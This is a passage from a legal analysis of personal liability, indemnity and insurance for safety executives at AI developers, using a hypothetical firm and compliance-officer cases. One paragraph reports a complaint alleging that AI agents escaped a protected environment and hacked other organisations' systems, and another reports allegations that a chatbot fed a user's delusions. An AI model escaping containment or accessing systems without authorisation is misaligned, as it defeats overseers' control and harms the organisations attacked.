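Someone injured in the Pellworth blackout cannot bring an oversight claim, because the safety executive owed the duty to Pellworth. Any damages would also go to Pellworth. Buying a share after the blackout would not let the injured person bring the claim.

If Pellworth went bankrupt, victims with unpaid claims would be creditors, so they would share in whatever the administrator recovered from its officers. Under a 2007 Delaware Supreme Court decision, creditors of a company that is insolvent but not in formal bankruptcy can sue its directors on the company's behalf, though not for breach of a duty owed to the creditors themselves.

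Victims can also sue over their own injuries, and several have named individuals as defendants. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman sued four OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, lists another suit against Altman and two against the co-founders of the chatbot company Character AI. The individuals named in those case titles are all founders or chief executives.

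A claim like that is about injury to a person, so the plaintiff does not need to prove bad faith towards the company. But an officer is not liable for a company's wrongs just because of their position. The plaintiff generally has to show that the officer personally took part in the harmful conduct or directed it. A safety executive who approved a release might meet that test, but one whose advice the board rejected probably would not.

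The best-known suit over the dangers of advanced AI names no individual defendants. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs get a court order against an unlawful or unfair business practice, or their money back, but not damages. Plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

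The suit could still matter to safety executives. The complaint alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later. It also describes attempts by AI agents to hack a university's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Once a company has received such a complaint, the officers responsible for these systems will struggle to say they had never heard of the problem. However, most of the opening pages concern the technology's general dangers, and Vice Chancellor Zurn's Boeing ruling required a warning to resemble the harm that followed. If the judge granted the order, an officer who knowingly helped the company defy it would be in far more serious trouble.

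### What a charter can remove

The 2022 change to section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter protect officers from paying damages, but only when stockholders sue over careless conduct for a loss of their own. If another company were buying Pellworth, and the safety executive carelessly gave stockholders a wrong description of her tests before they voted on the sale, the charter could protect her from their claim.

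A company's charter cannot protect officers from an oversight claim, because the claim alleges bad faith and belongs to the company. If the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that gross negligence was enough for oversight liability, officers would be far more exposed than directors, because a charter can protect directors, but not officers, from the company's own claims of gross negligence.

### Legal costs and indemnity

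Often the most valuable protection is advancement, in which the company pays an officer's legal costs while the case is still going on. Section 145 allows this as long as the officer promises to repay the money if it turns out that she was not entitled to it. Companies can choose whether to offer advancement, but many commit to it in their bylaws or in contracts with individual officers. Delaware courts enforce those commitments quickly, even when the company is the one suing the officer.

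Indemnity is the company's final payment of an officer's costs or liabilities. The limits depend on who sued.

- If an outsider sued, such as a victim of the blackout, the company can pay the officer's legal costs, any settlement and even a judgment. She must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct served the company's interests, or at least did not oppose them.
- If the company sued, or a stockholder did so on its behalf, it can pay only her legal costs, and the same condition applies. If she loses, it cannot pay even those unless the court decides that she fairly deserves it.

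The second rule stops Pellworth from reimbursing its officer for money she owes Pellworth. As a result, an honest safety executive may be better protected against a victim's lawsuit than against one from her own employer.

Anthropic's prospectus shows where these promises usually appear. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits to the filing, including five charter and bylaw documents and fourteen material contracts, some of them on indemnification and severance. A promise in an indemnification agreement is harder to withdraw after a quarrel than one in a bylaw, because a board can change a bylaw on its own but the company can't change a contract without the other party's consent. But an agreement can't expand what section 145 allows. Courts have refused to let companies use private agreements to pay settlements of derivative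 suits or to indemnify people who acted in bad faith.

A safety executive whose status as an officer is unclear may want to defeat an oversight claim by arguing that she was never one. But if the bylaws promise legal costs only to officers, not being an officer could cost her millions of dollars, as Sergey Aleynikov learned at Goldman Sachs. The statute guarantees legal costs to an officer who successfully defends a case, but for conduct after 2020 it covers only people on the same list that leaves out safety titles. Anyone taking one of these posts should therefore ask for a contract that names her and promises to advance her costs, whatever her title.

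### Insurance

Section 145 also lets a company buy insurance for its officers against liabilities it could not lawfully pay itself. Insurance is the only protection likely to cover money an officer owes the company. Directors' and officers' policies usually have one part that pays individuals when the company cannot, and other parts that reimburse or protect the company. Boeing's insurers funded the settlement over the two 737 MAX crashes.

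Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law, which could rule out cover for a bad-faith claim, but the exclusion normally applies only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed. In 2015, for example, Vice Chancellor Laster found after a trial that the chief executive of the food company Dole and another senior officer had breached their duty of loyalty when the chief executive bought the company. The defendants settled before a final judgment, and in 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court held that an insurer could not use the fraud exclusion to avoid its share of the cost. The court also held that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insurance against fraud.

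A second common exclusion applies to claims that one insured party brings against another, because insurers do not want to fund a company's disputes with its own managers. Policies with this exclusion usually make exceptions for derivative suits and for suits by a bankruptcy administrator, but a suit by the board or a new owner may not be covered. The executive would then have to rely on advancement and her own savings.

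Insurance cover may also shrink. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from AI that it could add to directors' and officers' policies. A policy with this exclusion would leave an AI developer's safety executive with almost no insurance. The company could insure its officers through its own insurance subsidiary, which Delaware has allowed since 2022, but the subsidiary is not allowed to cover a knowing violation of law once a final judgment has established it.

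### One claim followed to the end

Suppose a stockholder has cleared every obstacle and sued Pellworth's safety executive over Case A, in which she left the score out of the board papers. The executive has $6 million of her own. Pellworth advances $9 million for her defence and has $100 million of insurance for individuals, with the usual exclusions. If the case reaches judgment, the judge finds that she acted in bad faith and that her silence caused $150 million of the $600 million loss. In the last column, Pellworth itself sues her.

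| | Stockholder settles before trial | Stockholder wins at trial | Pellworth sues, then settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement or judgment | $60 million | $150 million | $4 million |
| Removed by the charter | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paid by Pellworth as indemnity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paid by insurers | $60 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paid by the executive | Nothing | $6 million | $4 million |
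| Advanced by Pellworth for her defence | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Fees of the lawyers suing her | $12 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| Pellworth's net result from the suit | Gain of $39 million | Loss of $4 million | Loss of $13 million |

In the first column, the insurers pay because no judge has made a final finding against her. Pellworth lets her keep the $9 million for her defence. It can do this only if directors with no stake in the case, or another independent decision-maker, find that she acted in good faith.

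The second column is far worse for her because the final judgment triggers the exclusion and she also has to repay the advance. She owes $159 million and can pay $6 million. Winning leaves the company $43 million worse off than settling would have. Both sides know this before the trial starts, so a stockholder with a strong case usually aims for the insurance money.

The third column shows why even an angry board might not sue. Pellworth's policy doesn't cover a claim by the company itself, and its bylaws require it to pay for her defence, so it can expect to lose money even if it recovers nearly everything she has. The board might sue anyway to show regulators and customers that she deceived it. If an administrator sued after Pellworth's bankruptcy, the outcome would be closer to the first column, because the policy covers that suit and the administrator would aim to settle for whatever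 remained of the $100 million after the other defendants' legal costs.

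## Whether personal liability would improve safety work: arguments and the record of security and compliance chiefs

Few plaintiffs could sue a safety executive, and insurers would usually pay most of any settlement, so any safety benefit from liability would come from changing what people do before an accident. No safety executive at an AI developer is known to have faced an oversight suit, so the best evidence comes from people who held similar posts in computer security and banking.

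### The case for liability

Officers see problems before directors do, which was one of Laster's reasons for extending the duty to them. That is a reason to put the duty on a safety executive too, but it doesn't show that the threat of damages would change what she does, since she can already lose her job.

Dismissal is a weak sanction when the harm comes late. Suppose the executive owns $20 million of the company's shares, and releasing a model on time would raise their value by 2%. She gains $400,000 by staying silent about a safety problem. She may have left by the time an accident happens, and dismissal would not take back shares she already owns. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) defends oversight liability as a remedy for such short-termism, for managers who prefer not to know about problems, and for compliance programmes that exist only for show.

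Damages are also a weak threat to an executive who hides a result. If a hidden result leads to an accident one time in 20, and a plaintiff reaches her own money after one accident in ten, her chance of paying is 0.5%. With $6 million to lose, her expected cost is $30,000, far less than she gains by hiding it. Liability would have to deter her mainly through years of litigation, the publication of her emails and the difficulty of finding another senior post, all of which she would face even if an insurer paid the damages.

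*Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that it makes little sense to let directors decide whether to pursue people who enriched the company at others' expense. A board may indeed be lenient towards an officer whose silence was profitable. But this supports regulation more than oversight suits, because a Delaware court would measure only the company's loss. If the people harmed never make the company pay, there is little to recover from the officer.

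The most practical argument is that a legal duty helps a safety executive who is under pressure to keep quiet. She can tell the chief executive that leaving out a test score would expose her to personal liability, and her own lawyer would agree. Jamal El-Hindi, then acting head of the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, made a version of this argument in 2017. He said that holding Thomas Haider, who had been MoneyGram's compliance chief, accountable "strengthens the compliance profession".

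### Four people whom governments pursued

Haider and the three people below faced government action rather than stockholder suits, under legal standards that differed from Delaware's. But each held a job meant to find and stop a particular kind of harm.

#### Thomas Haider, MoneyGram

MoneyGram transfers money between thousands of outlets, and swindlers used some of them to collect from their victims. In 2006 and 2007 Haider's fraud staff proposed a policy for closing high-risk outlets. In April 2007 they sent him spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets that accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. Haider had the authority to close them, but the sales department objected and he left most of them open, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*.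 He had also organised compliance so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally did not receive the fraud staff's figures.

In December 2014, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. Prosecutors sued to collect it. Haider argued that the Bank Secrecy Act did not make individuals responsible for a company's failures. The judge disagreed because the Act allows penalties against people such as partners and directors, Thomson Reuters reported. In May 2017, Haider settled for $250,000, accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters, and admitted the conduct.

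Haider had a legal duty and the power to act, yet he gave way to the sales department, which counts against the idea that a duty makes officers more willing to resist pressure. However, Crowell's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) noted that the penalty appeared to be the largest FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual, so he had little reason to expect one in 2007. His case shows that a duty nobody enforces is weak, but leaves open how he would have behaved if he had feared a penalty.

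#### Claudia Russ Anderson, Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, accused Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the division responsible, of failing between 2013 and 2016 to challenge the incentive scheme credibly or set up effective controls. The OCC also accused her of playing down the misconduct and giving the agency false, incomplete or misleading information, according to Banking Dive.

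The OCC began proceedings against Russ Anderson in January 2020, and she disputed every charge. In January 2025 the OCC's acting head ordered her to pay $10 million and banned her from banking for life. She appealed the next day, arguing that the regulator had scapegoated her and prosecuted her unconstitutionally (Hill, 2025, *OCC 'Erred Across The Board,' Ex-Wells Fargo Exec Says*).

That October, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set the decision aside. She paid no penalty and admitted nothing, but she must show the order to the head of any bank before taking a job there. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that the agency's actions were fully supported and that she had lost millions of dollars in pay. The OCC had already settled with two other former Wells Fargo executives for a total of $150,000, after ordering them to pay $8.5 million (American Banker, *OCC settles its last remaining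 Wells Fargo case for $0*).

#### Joseph Sullivan, Uber

In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had recently testified to it. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC until a new chief executive took over.

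A federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, a former Uber security officer, in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). On appeal he argued that if the obstruction charge rested on withholding information, prosecutors had to prove he had a duty to disclose it (Bloomberg Law, *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction*, 2025). He lost the appeal in March 2025, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

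#### Timothy Brown, SolarWinds

After hackers broke into SolarWinds, stockholders sued its directors in Delaware and lost. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Brown, its security chief, for fraud, alleging that they had knowingly overstated its defences to investors. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let a narrow set of fraud claims proceed against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC permanently dropped those claims too in November 2025, and Brown paid no penalty. The agency said the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not concede that the claims were wrong.

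| Person and post | Legal route | Where the case ended | Concealment | Nearest claim in Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haider, chief compliance officer | Civil suit under the Bank Secrecy Act | $250,000 and a three-year ban | Admitted that he kept fraud figures from the analysts who needed them | Red flags, if he acted in bad faith |
| Russ Anderson, group risk officer | Bank regulator's own proceedings | No penalty | Alleged, from the regulator | Red flags, if she knowingly played down the misconduct |
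| Sullivan, chief security officer | Criminal prosecution | Two convictions and probation | Proved to a jury | A cover-up, like the claim against eXp's chief executive |
| Brown, security chief | Securities fraud suit | Dropped | Alleged, from investors | Disloyal false statements, not a failure of oversight |

Four well-known cases are too few to establish a pattern, and governments chose them partly for their prominence. Still, the only one of the four executives whom a court found guilty had deliberately hidden something. The OCC accused Russ Anderson of both concealment and poor work, and a Delaware judge would have had to separate the two.

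### What critics fear

#### Good people will refuse the job

Allen worried about this in 1996 when he explained why directors should rarely be liable. Security chiefs share the concern. Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026*, a survey of 650 of them worldwide, found that 78% were concerned about their own liability for security incidents. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* reports that the figure was 56% a year earlier and that nearly all respondents now handle AI governance.

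Worry about personal liability does not always keep people from becoming security chiefs. In a survey of security decision-makers in Britain and the United States, published by the security company BlackFog in December 2024, 70% said stories about personal liability had made them think worse of the role, but only 15% said the threat of prosecution was stopping them from taking such a post (TechRadar, *Security leaders don't want to be held personally liable for attacks*). BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability* puts the sample at 400 people, while Security Magazine's *70% of cybersecurity leaders influenced by personal liability concerns* (2024) puts it at more than 500. An undated survey by the research firm Gartner, *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?*, found that 9% of 100 respondents were looking for a job with better protection.

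These results come from surveys, two of them by companies that sell to security chiefs. They do not show whether the people who stayed away were better than those who took the jobs, or whether employers had to pay more. Protection through contracts and insurance may matter more than the liability rule. In Gartner's sample, 25% were updating their employment contracts, for example to add legal assurances, and Gartner's *Are U.S. Organizations Insuring Against CISO Liability Risk?* found that only 40% were covered by directors' and officers' insurance. Aneiros and Woody (2023) expected a rise in oversight claims to put pressure on that insurance, which would make it harder to cover the rest.

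Fewer people are qualified for safety work at AI developers than for computer security, so losing 15% of them would do more harm. But OpenAI's safety posts have changed hands repeatedly without anyone suing their holders, which suggests that other things drive people out before liability does.

#### Staff will write less down

The SEC built its claims in the SolarWinds case partly on employees' frank internal comments about weak security. Industry leaders worried that this strategy would "weaponize" honest assessments and discourage security chiefs from recording weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) says the case alarmed in-house gatekeepers.

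Gartner's survey gives evidence for both sides. To protect themselves, 60% of respondents were documenting who does what when an incident happens. This creates more records, but of responsibilities rather than weaknesses. More worryingly, 27% were letting another department, such as legal or compliance, decide when a breach had officially occurred. An AI developer's safety team could similarly send a model's raw scores to the lawyers and let them decide whether it had crossed a threshold. Nobody on the safety team would then have formally recognised a red flag.

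An officer like Pellworth's safety executive still has good reason to put her own warnings in writing. But a tester on her staff who thinks an email might become evidence against her may prefer to phone. A company can counter this by making a written report a routine part of every test, so that a missing report would stand out more than a bad score.

#### The wrong person will take the blame

In BlackFog's *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024), 34% of respondents called the prosecution of individuals a "no-win" situation, in which security leaders face consequences inside the company if they report failings and prosecution if they don't.

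The Uber case supports the argument that liability falls on security and compliance chiefs rather than the executives above them. Trial evidence indicated that Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, knew of the breach and the payment, but prosecutors never charged him. Wells Fargo is a counterexample, because the executives who set the sales targets paid penalties and the risk officer ultimately did not. Its former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty in 2020. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division where staff opened the unauthorized accounts, agreed to pay $17 million and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

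Under Delaware law, an officer can normally meet her duty by reporting a problem upward, but that law does not protect her from dismissal for doing so. She is most at risk when the chief executive informally tells her to leave something out of a report and she complies, because the record will show her omission but not the instruction.

Liability may also get a safety executive more attention from senior management. In BlackFog's survey, 47% of British respondents said that scrutiny of security leaders had made senior management take the subject more seriously (SC Magazine UK, *Negative CISO Stories Reflect in Opinions of the Role*). Of all respondents, 44% said their company had introduced processes to reduce its exposure (ITPro, *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*).

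#### Judges will reason from hindsight

Earlier warnings look obvious after a disaster. *Conceptualizing Caremark* observes that oversight suits now follow virtually every corporate fiasco, so an officer can expect to be sued after one whether or not she behaved badly.

Many oversight suits are dismissed early. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (Weinberg Center, 2023) found that about 44% of claims survived a motion to dismiss in the first 14 months after the 2019 Blue Bell ruling, and about 8% (one opinion in twelve) over the next two years. The fall may partly reflect better procedures at the companies. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) reviewed every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and concluded that the supposed revolution in directors' duties is "more rhetoric than reality". Shiman repeated the argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026.

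Shiman complains that the reputation of oversight liability has grown even though courts rarely impose it. He also finds that the perceived threat has changed how boards behave. If so, companies improve their monitoring with little legal risk to individuals, as supporters of liability want. But they may also be spending money and attention on a legal danger that hardly exists, and an executive who learns how small it is may stop being deterred.

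Kershaw (2025), in *Where Is the Care in Caremark?*, argues that objective factors drive oversight rulings and that courts should say so openly. If he is right, a finding of bad faith may sometimes really be a judgment that the defendant did the job badly. A safety executive could then be less protected than the official test implies, particularly after an accident with many victims. The Boeing ruling is somewhat reassuring, since the judge refused to treat routine reports as red flags even after the door plug came off.

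### Britain's Senior Managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began for banks in March 2016. A bank must give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map showing how they fit together. Regulators approve people before they take these posts, which include head of risk and head of compliance.

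When a British bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that failure, because the government dropped a plan to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps. The "reasonable steps" standard is close to negligence and far stricter on managers than Delaware's bad faith standard. Regulators also forbid banks to pay a manager's fine, whereas in Delaware an insurer can fund an officer's settlement.

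The case of Carlos Abarca shows how the British standard differs from Delaware's. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in April 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. The supplier had assured the bank that it was ready, and Abarca did not do enough to check. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined him £81,620. It did not have to show that he had knowingly neglected his duties. In Delaware, an officer who sought an assurance and honestly relied on it would almost certainly win an oversight case.

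When the authority evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the firms were answering their own supervisor and the survey could not show how managers would have behaved without the regime. Few enforcement cases against senior managers have followed, so any effect probably comes more from the written responsibilities than from punishment. The rules are also a burden, and in July 2025 the government proposed reforms meant to halve it.

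### What carries over to AI developers

Assigning responsibilities in writing is the easiest part to copy. The EU's code of practice already asks AI developers for something similar, and Anthropic publishes a list of its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties. A clear list helps both sides in a lawsuit. It also makes it less likely that two officers will each assume the other has passed on a warning, as in the case of Pellworth's head of product.

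British regulators' supervision of banks is harder to copy. They know the banks, approve the managers and can examine the managers' work before anything fails. No US regulator does this for AI developers, and a Delaware suit comes only after the loss.

Banking and computer security also have more settled standards than AI development. Haider had to report suspicious transactions under government rules. An AI developer largely chooses its own tests and thresholds, and the safety executive often helps draft them. Personal liability for ignoring a threshold gives her a reason to draft it vaguely, for example by promising "appropriate safeguards" above a certain score instead of a second test. That would reduce her legal risk but protect the public less. Requiring companies to set specific thresholds, or having outside bodies set them, would remove much of this incentive.

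Outside testing could deter executives from hiding results more than larger damages would. The UK AI Security Institute has run its own attacks with OpenAI's models, and a safety executive who expects someone else to repeat her tests has much less to gain by hiding a score. In the earlier example, the chance that a hidden result would ever have consequences for her was 0.5%. If independent testers examined half of all new models before release and reliably found what she had hidden, her chance of being exposed before anyone was hurt would be at least 50%.
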